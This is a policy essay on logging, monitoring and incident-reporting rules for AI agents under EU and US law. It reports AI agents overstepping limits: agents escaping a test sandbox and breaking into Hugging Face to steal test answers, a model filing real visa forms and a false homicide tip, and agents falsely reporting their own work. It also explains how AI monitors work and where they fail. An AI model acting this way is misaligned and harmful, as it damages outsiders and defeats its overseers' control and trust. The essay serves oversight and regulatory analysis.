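Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The same distinction would suit agents. An agent would need an identifier to open an account or pay from one, but not to look at a public price list, at least if it sends requests at a reasonable rate.

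### What a log has to contain

Once the wholesaler knows whom to ask, it needs a record of what happened. In AAIF's example, an agent issues a refund within seconds, and the company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. In the invented record below, the purchasing agent has told a sub-agent to buy glove samples.

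| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 20417, December 3, 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Acting agent | PA-1.7, started at 10:31:40 | Which agent paid |
| Delegation chain | Manufacturer → purchasing manager → PA-1 → PA-1.7 | On whose authority |
| Task | Buy samples from three approved suppliers | Whether the payment fits the task |
| Versions | Model, system prompt and payment policy, each with its version number | Which set-up was running |
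| Data used | Supplier's quote no. 3312 | Where the price came from |
| Permission | Up to $50 per sample order, until 12:00 | Whether the agent could pay |
| Request | Pay $38.50 to supplier 118 for two pairs | What the agent tried to do |
| Decision | Allowed by rule 6; no human approval required | Why the software let it through |
| Result | Bank confirmed $38.50 at 10:42:09, with a reference number | What actually happened |
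| Shared budget | $412.00 before, $373.50 after | Whether the total held |
| Person able to stop it | Purchasing manager on duty | Who was supervising |
| Fingerprints | Of record 20416 and of this record | Whether anyone has altered the log |

The log should record the request and the result in separate fields. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the sub-agent may try again, and a log of requests alone would show two payment requests but not whether the bank made both payments. The result should come from the bank, because an agent's own report can be false, as Shapira and colleagues found.

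The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Otherwise a malfunctioning agent could overwrite the record of its malfunction, leaving a careful manufacturer unable to prove that it had set the right limits.

Futurium's *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission discussion forum, recommends an append-only log, to which software can add records but not change them, with each record linked to the previous one by a fingerprint. If R(n) is record number n and H is a function that turns any text into a short, practically unique code, the fingerprint is

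h(n) = H(R(n), h(n − 1)).

Changing the $38.50 in record 20417 would change that record's fingerprint, so it would no longer match the copy stored in record 20418. The post presents this as a way to detect tampering without a trusted third party, but a deployer that controls the whole log could escape detection by recalculating every later fingerprint as well. Someone outside should therefore keep a copy of a recent fingerprint, which takes up almost no space and reveals nothing about the payments.

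The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Article 26). These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. They probably won't cover the purchasing agent. The Act also doesn't settle how detailed a log has to be. The Futurium post argues for recording a decision and a reason for every consequential action, but it also promotes a tool that does this. According to the post, the biggest uncertainty for deployers is what certifiers will ask to see.

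Six months is short for some purposes. The wholesaler might not discover for a year that someone had copied its price list, and lawsuits often start even later. It would make sense to keep the bare record of a payment or login for years, but to keep the emails and documents that the agent read for a much shorter time unless an incident makes them evidence.

### Who watches, and for what

Under the same timetable, deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to monitor how those systems run. The most detailed US instructions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google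 and Meta reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The guidance's two detection practices are to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. To recognise unexpected activity, a company first has to specify what it expects. The preparation practices that help with this include telling agents the scope and limits of their task, restricting network access to an approved list where possible, and routing that access through a monitored gateway. If the purchasing agent may contact only 40 suppliers and a bank, a connection to anyone else triggers an alert, and detecting it doesn't require AI.

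NSA (2026) lists three kinds of harm that control incidents can cause, each of which suggests signals to monitor. The first is unsanctioned network activity, such as the purchasing agent contacting a site that isn't on its list. The second is data exfiltration, in which the agent moves sensitive data to an unauthorised place, for instance by attaching the price archive to an email. The third is system compromise, in which the agent exploits a weakness to gain unauthorised access. Microsoft adds unusual outputs, shifts in the confidence scores of the software that classifies them, and sudden increases in user complaints. If an agent deals with outsiders, their complaints matter as much, and the federal guidance recommends a channel for receiving them. With such a channel, the wholesaler could have reported the flood of price checks within minutes.

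The guidance doesn't count an action as a control incident if an attacker instructed the agent to take it, for example through text hidden on a web page. A monitor should send an alert either way, since nobody can tell at first who or what caused the action.

Nobody can read everything a busy agent does. Johnson reports on testimony that Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, gave to Congress in October. Painter said there is so much data that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal use. It starts with activation probes, which check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. A model then reviews the agent's work, followed by an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

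A manufacturer that rents its model can't copy the first layer, because probes need access to the model's internal calculations. Any duty to use them therefore belongs with the model provider or whoever hosts the model. The manufacturer can monitor its gateway, payments and logs. It should also name a person who receives the alerts and has the authority to stop the agent. Otherwise no one may act on the alerts, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails.

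A model provider sees patterns that no single deployer could. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps quarterly, on how their models behave in use. These could cover reliability, cheating on tasks, misuse, and attempts by agents inside the company to escape their limits. Regulators or auditors might see more than the public. The cards would tell the manufacturer some of what it now doesn't know about other customers' experience. Providers already have most of the data, but no law requires such cards. If a company alone decides what to publish, it can choose flattering figures.

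### Checking the monitor

Johnson writes that the federal guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The passage he quotes makes a narrower recommendation, which is to test control measures with both people and AI systems before deploying them, and to use AI testers only where actions outside their task couldn't harm critical systems. The passage supports involving people in testing the monitor, but it doesn't forbid a monitor that consists entirely of AI.

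OpenAI lists three ways of evaluating its monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attacks by testers. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test specific claims, including whether monitors cover every place where the company uses its models internally, whether they would detect a model operating there without authorisation, and whether the monitors can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

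The manufacturer could ask similar questions at much lower cost. It could compare its list of agents with its payments for AI services to find any agents that nobody monitors. It could then run harmless test events, such as an order above the agent's limit to a dummy supplier, to see whether the alert reaches the right person.

A rule for monitors should count false alarms as well as detections, because requiring only a high detection rate would encourage monitors that people ignore. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten false alarms a day and one genuine alert every 11 days, so only about one alert in 112 will be genuine. If it flags 0.1% of harmless actions instead, about one alert in 12 will be genuine. The detection rate is the same in both cases,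 but a manager who sees ten false alarms a day will probably stop checking them.

Even a well-tested monitor may not stay reliable. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines "monitorability" as how easily people can follow an AI system's actions and notice when it departs from what they intended. AISI considers the limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's tests of frontier models before release found many of the properties that make agents monitorable to be weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

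These results concern frontier models and don't show how often monitors miss something at an ordinary company, but they are a good reason not to write a particular monitoring technique into law. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitors often read the text in which an agent plans its actions, as well as the actions themselves. A bank's record of a payment, by contrast, doesn't depend on how openly a model writes about its plans. A rule could require records of actions from sources outside the agent, and a new test of the monitor whenever the model changes.

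### Costs, and what remains unsolved

A complete log of what an agent does also records what its users do. The purchasing manager's employer could read every request the manager types, and a personal agent's log might contain its user's medical appointments and messages. In a reply to the Futurium post, Remy Wehrung warns of "permanent suspicion" and observes that regulators don't review every keystroke of bank employees. The tool's promoter, Henri Sirkkavaara, answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people. A good monitor would work this way, but someone would still have to collect the data for scoring.

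Hadfield and colleagues would reduce the exposure by collecting little data, setting rules for who may use it, and placing sensitive data in escrow with a neutral third party. After an agent caused harm, the third party would disclose only what due process required. A log can also store an email's fingerprint instead of its text, which the company keeps separately and deletes before the log. However, an investigator may need the deleted text. Microsoft also sees a need to reconcile privacy-friendly logging defaults with incident response.

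Pseudonyms protect a buyer's identity less well when an agent buys physical goods, because the supplier needs a delivery address, which usually identifies the buyer. They work better when an agent only collects quotes or buys data. Registries also need protection, because anyone who breaks into one could connect thousands of agents to their owners.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem. A supplier that can see an agent's underlying models and goals may learn how badly the manufacturer needs gloves. The manufacturer can disclose only the spending limit for one order, or have a registry confirm only that the order is within the agent's authority.

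Storage costs depend on what the company keeps. If the agent's 1,000 daily records are two kilobytes each, six months of records take up less than 400 megabytes. Adding a half-megabyte screenshot to each record raises the total to about 90 gigabytes, which is affordable for one agent, but 10,000 agents would need roughly 900 terabytes. Checking alerts will probably cost a small firm more than storing records.

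Registration could also exclude small developers. A $50,000 bond would barely affect a large company but might force a student with a useful shopping agent to give up. Werbach addresses this by requiring no bond in the first two of his tiers. But Chaffer and colleagues argue that uncertainty about liability also favours large companies, which can afford to manage it. Clear and cheap registration might therefore help small firms, provided large platforms don't accept only their own partners' identifiers. AAIF promotes formats for identities and records that would work across suppliers.

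Open models are a harder case because their developers can't know who runs each copy. A duty to register every copy would amount to a ban on publishing such models. The duty should fall on whoever runs the agent, and only when the agent does something that requires identification. Someone who downloads a model to summarise their own notes would then have nothing to register.

These measures do not identify an agent whose operator refuses to register it. Banks and suppliers can turn such agents away, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that restrictions on payments may push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in way to identify users. It is also unclear which record an agent should inherit when it is formed by a merger, or why a registry in one country should reveal a name to a wholesaler in another.

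## Deciding which incidents must be reported

A company that logs and monitors its agents will find many more odd events than regulators want reported, such as an agent repeating a payment, opening a folder it didn't need, or logging in to a stranger's website. Under EU law and the laws of three US states, whether the company must report an event depends mainly on how much harm resulted, while under US federal guidance it depends on whether the agent broke its operator's limits.

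### Four definitions

| | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Control incident | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | EU AI Act, Article 3 | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | The same guidance |
| Status | Binding on providers of systemic-risk models now, and of high-risk systems from December 2027 | Binding in California now, and in New York and Illinois from the start of 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
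| Event | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | One of four listed events involving a frontier model | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits | A foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident that did not happen |
| Harm required | One of four serious outcomes | Death, injury or catastrophe in three of the four events | None | None |
| Covers testing? | Disputed | Yes, with an exception for deception that a test was designed to elicit | Yes | Yes |

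For now, the AI Act requires only model providers to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must track, document and report these incidents, along with possible corrective measures. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty under Article 73 once the high-risk rules apply. The glove manufacturer has neither duty because it doesn't supply a model or a high-risk system.

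An incident is serious under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. Agent Liability EU, a website for deployers, lists them as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague and that industry has widely criticised them.

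The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 would narrow some of these terms. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), whether property damage is serious would depend partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. In *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), A&O Shearman interprets the draft as making only significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights reportable. The draft concerns high-risk systems, but the same definition covers models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of reporting, but a definition that requires serious harm makes the warning rather late.

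According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four listed events involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The fourth event, which requires no harm, occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

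The federal definition of a control incident, from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes actions by an agent that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define its task or keep it under human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident without hacking anything. Nobody has yet defined how large an action must be to count as "significant", since the agencies leave a common severity score to future work.

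*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI services to report illegal content to the government. The regulation concerns what a system produces, so it would not obviously cover an agent that logs in to an account without permission.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents got out and compromised part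 of Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to.

The break-in easily fits the federal definition of a control incident, although the agencies published that definition only in October. The agents did something significant that nobody had asked for, and in doing so broke out of the sandbox that marked the limits of their task. If OpenAI's staff had found a way out of the sandbox and closed it before any agent used it, that would have been a near miss.

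The state definition fits the break-in poorly. The break-in injured nobody and caused nothing like $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only as the kind of incident that involves deception. Arnold and Llerena examine each element of that category. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and early public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish, because the financial damage was limited and far less serious than mass injury. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

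Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the definition as well as its high threshold. A company often has to investigate to find out whether a model deceived it or whether the risk has increased. Reports are meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before the duty to report begins.

### Whether OpenAI had to notify the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the break-in, because it caused none of the four outcomes. They add that the Commission's guidelines for model providers do count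 cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

The outcome that concerns fundamental rights is probably the most open to argument. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a break-in that exposed many people's personal data might qualify. But then the duty to report would depend on which files the agents happened to open. A break-in to a server that held customers' names could be reportable, while an equally dangerous break-in to a server that held only test answers would not be.

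Another dispute is whether the Act applies to testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the disagreement, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

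Scannell's reading is closer to the text of the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market release. The definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that the duty to report serious incidents starts only once a model is on the market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since the customers of a hacked platform suffer the same harm whether or not the model is for sale. It also has narrower support, because Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would be harder to apply to it, although OpenAI was running it without its usual filters.

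No court has settled either dispute, and the AI Office has so far requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic but issued no findings. For now, companies choose their own reading. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about agents that had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or about agents that had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be applying a fairly narrow reading of "serious incident". That reading may be correct, in which case the public could not rely on OpenAI to disclose such events.

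The Commission has tried to make it less risky for companies to report doubtful cases. According to act legal, its position is that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by filing a report. That helps with regulators, but a lawyer for an injured company would still want to read the report for evidence.

### Twenty visa applications

In May 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted a visa application through the public form on the US State Department's website, and in August it submitted 19 more. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that none were processed and that the model did not compromise the department's systems. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model submitted them after practice environments had failed to load.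 Anthropic discovered them while reviewing test transcripts and has since restricted live web access in its evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Another Anthropic model had sent the false tip, about an unsolved murder, to the police in Philadelphia.

The visa applications meet neither of the definitions based on harm. No one was hurt, the department's systems kept working, and no published account mentions lasting damage to property or anyone's rights. Even the Commission's broad reading would not bring them under the AI Act, because a form on an American government site has no evident effect on the EU market. The applications also don't fit the state laws' definition of an event involving deception. If the model deceived anyone, it deceived the State Department, not Anthropic, and twenty incomplete forms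 do little to demonstrate a catastrophic risk.

Submitting the visa forms probably amounts to a control incident. The model may well have been told to fill in a visa form, but on a practice site. The federal definition covers implicit limits, so nobody needs to have told the model "don't apply for real visas". The agencies mention, as possible control incidents, unauthorised communications with outsiders and the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error. A sceptic could still argue that an unprocessed web form isn't "significant". If a network filter had blocked the forms before they left Anthropic's systems, the event would have been a near miss.

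The government took it more seriously than harm-based definitions would suggest. The White House's AI task force said that notifying it of incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the statement did not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it did not make clear what penalties a company would face. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, which is a weak basis for a binding duty.

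### Why events in testing escape the law

Neither case was clearly reportable under current law, for two reasons. The AI Act's duties for models depend on a product being on the market, while the state laws depend on a listed harm. SB 53 doesn't require a model to have been released, so a model that injured someone during a test could trigger a report, but its high threshold limits its use in these cases. The AI Act has a high threshold as well as the market requirement.

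This matters more because more than one company has had such accidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models compromised the systems of three organisations during tests run with an outside partner. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test at an outside lab.

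There are good reasons to cover training, evaluation and internal use. If an agent breaks into an outsider's systems, the outsider has to repair them whether or not the developer sells the model. Tests can also be riskier than ordinary use, because a developer may switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. Arnold and Llerena add that developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that the models they use internally will usually be more capable than those they sell. If that gap grows, a government that hears only about released products will learn of new dangers late.

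According to Huxiu, Illinois regulates AI development, but the main disclosure duties in state laws still begin at deployment. SB 53 requires summaries of internal use, but these cover expected risks rather than incidents that have already happened. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws also restrict whom the state can share information about incidents with.

The strongest objection to requiring reports of incidents in testing is that tests exist to provoke bad behaviour. An agent that attacks a dummy server inside a sandbox has done what the testers wanted, and a regulator would learn little from a report about it. A duty to report could also penalise careful companies, because companies that test less will find less to report. Arnold and Llerena would address the second concern by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking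 for problems, and by letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports.

On the first concern, it seems better to base reporting on where the agent acted than on what the test was for. Actions on dummy systems inside the test environment would need no individual report, but anything the agent did to real systems outside it would count. A rule that defines deployment as running with access to real systems already draws this line, since a test becomes a deployment once the agent can reach those systems, even if nobody intended it. Regulators would not need to decide what OpenAI had designed its test to elicit, or when a model had reached the EU market. Scannell's objection is still a good reason to write this into the Act, because a company shouldn't have to guess whether an official's analogy with a virus applies to it.

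### Choosing a threshold

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found several ways to define what people must report. A rule can list incidents, or set thresholds for outcomes, for a system's behaviour or for breaches of procedure. It can also invite reports of anything that seems wrong. They do not think the evidence yet shows which approach suits AI, but experience in these industries does show problems that wording can cause.

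When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or that they were "safety-related". One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. A developer could similarly avoid reporting an incident by denying that anything "deceptive", as the state definition puts it, had happened. Precise wording can also leave gaps. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In a 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

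The table applies four possible thresholds to the two real cases and two invented ones. In the first invented case, the purchasing agent breaks into the wholesaler's portal. In the second, the same agent tries to log in but the company's gateway blocks it.

| A report is due when there is | Hugging Face | Visa forms | Portal break-in | Blocked login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed grave harm | Disputed | No | Probably not | No |
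| An unauthorised effect on an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A broken operator limit | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| A near miss or anything worse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the reporting threshold depends on the operator's limits, the manufacturer could argue that the break-in broke no limit, because it never told its agent not to log in to unfamiliar sites. A more careful company that had banned such logins in writing would clearly have a control incident to report. The federal definition reduces this problem by including implicit limits, but a company would have good reason to dispute which limits it had implied. The problem matters little in voluntary guidance for preventing accidents, but in a binding law it would reward companies for setting few limits.

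An unauthorised effect on an outsider is a better trigger for a mandatory report, because it doesn't depend on the company's own rules or require anyone to prove deception. It does require a definition of "unauthorised", and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how much people can disagree about one. If a website owner's objection to a shopping agent were enough to create an incident, companies would have to report millions of ordinary visits. The duty could therefore cover a narrower list: access past a password or other technical barrier, false submissions to a public authority, unauthorised payments, and deletion or alteration of someone else's data. A company can check its logs for each of these. The list would also cover the Hugging Face and visa-form cases without anyone having to estimate a catastrophic risk.

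Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be required. These criteria describe well what a regulator wants to know. But if "unexpected" were a legal test, developers could use the carmakers' tactics, because a developer can always say that it expected some misbehaviour. Arnold and Llerena partly answer this by letting an agency refine the categories over time and remove types of event once people understand them well.

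### What near misses add, and what they cost

Most failures cause no serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If incidents involving AI agents followed the same pattern as the hospital incidents, a rule limited to major harm would miss more than 99% of them. Nobody knows whether they do, and the hospital figures include only the incidents that staff chose to report.

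The purchasing agent's blocked login means little by itself, since the gateway worked. But if 500 companies reported that agents built on the same model had tried passwords they found in old emails, the model provider would have evidence of a fault before any of the agents broke into a portal. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU already have some reason to look for such patterns. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the EU's code of practice mentions near misses three times, for example as a reason to reassess a provider's safety framework, but the AI Act never mentions them. Providers therefore have to take near misses into account under the code, but the Act doesn't require them to report any.

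Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system with reports of doubtful use, and agents produce records much faster than nurses or pilots do. After finding a fourth case in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If the law had required a report for every flagged transcript, a regulator spending three minutes on each would have needed about 230 working years to read them all. Anthropic gave a total only for incidents of this severity, so the number of lesser ones is unknown.

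Unlike a hospital, a company that runs AI agents can count blocked logins automatically, so it can submit one table a quarter instead of 10,000 reports. The table would show whether the rate was rising or whether one model was much worse than another, and the regulator could then ask for the full records of a few cases. The company also wouldn't have to write up minor events while dealing with a serious one. But counts are comparable only if companies count the same things, so the regulator would have to define a blocked login as carefully as a break-in. A company with stricter monitors would also report more near misses, so treating a high count as proof of danger would discourage good monitoring.

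### Combining mandatory and voluntary channels

Mandatory reports in the nine industries generally concern severe harm, and near-miss reports tend to be voluntary. Mandates can produce many reports. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers, which have a legal duty to report, submit about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Mandates may also change behaviour. Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices.

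Voluntary channels need to protect the people who report, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. For the same reason, systems that try to support both learning and punishment are rare. The best-known voluntary channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim also credit its success partly to the industry's early involvement in the design.

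The American railroads show that copying the design of aviation's reporting system isn't enough. Their regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may resemble rail more than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, they have almost no labour unions to help run such a programme, and their models cause harm in many industries at once. A close partnership between regulator and industry helped in aviation, but in AI it could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

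A workable combination would have three levels. Companies would have to report each event in which an agent had one of the listed effects on an outsider, or caused death, injury or other grave harm, including during a test. Large developers would also have to submit regular counts of control incidents and near misses that stayed inside their own systems. Anyone, including employees and small deployers such as the glove manufacturer, could send details of a near miss to a separate body with no power to punish. Arnold and Llerena support the same general trade-off, in which a law can cover a wide range of events if each report takes little work, but should keep the demanding disclosures for a narrower group.

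The manufacturer would then have to report the portal break-in but could choose whether to report the blocked login. It probably wouldn't unless a report took a minute and led to a fix. Developers may have stronger reasons not to report, because an account of a near miss can reveal an unreleased model's abilities to competitors. If they stayed out of voluntary reporting, as most railroads did, the mandatory counts would still show that something was wrong with a model but wouldn't identify the problem.

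## Reporting an incident: who, to whom and how fast

A developer whose agent causes a reportable incident may have only 24 hours to tell an authority, and each law names a different one. Most of these duties fall on companies that develop models or sell software. The glove manufacturer has almost no reporting duties under AI law, but like any other business it must report a breach of personal data.

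### Who reports, and when the clock starts

| Law | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days | Binding |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
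| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
| The same three laws, if people are in imminent danger | Frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | Discovery of the danger | 24 hours | As above |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | Binding |
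| EU code of practice | Model provider that signed it | As under Article 55 | Awareness | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | Awareness by the provider or deployer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
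| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a digital product | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Awareness | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Binding since September 11, 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that controls the personal data | Data-protection authority | Awareness | 72 hours | Binding |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. A developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until its own investigation shows, for example, that the model deceived it. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable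 belief that one has. SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, uses only the reasonable-belief standard, which leaves a developer less room to wait for its investigators. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three states set fines for missed reports, but only for large developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue). California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these fines.

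Article 55 of the AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days, even in the amended version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But a provider that has signed the code of practice must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

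Under Article 73, the reporting period can start before the provider knows about the incident. If a hospital notices a serious incident on Monday and tells the provider on Friday, the provider may have four fewer days to report it. Article 26 will reduce such delays by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the postponed start dates for high-risk systems in the table above. Article 73 applies only to these systems, so it can have no practical effect before those dates.

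The 2026 amendments also changed who receives some of these reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report to it directly. An AI developer that sells a high-risk agent built on its own model would therefore deal only with the AI Office, while a software firm that builds a similar agent on another company's model might deal with several national authorities.

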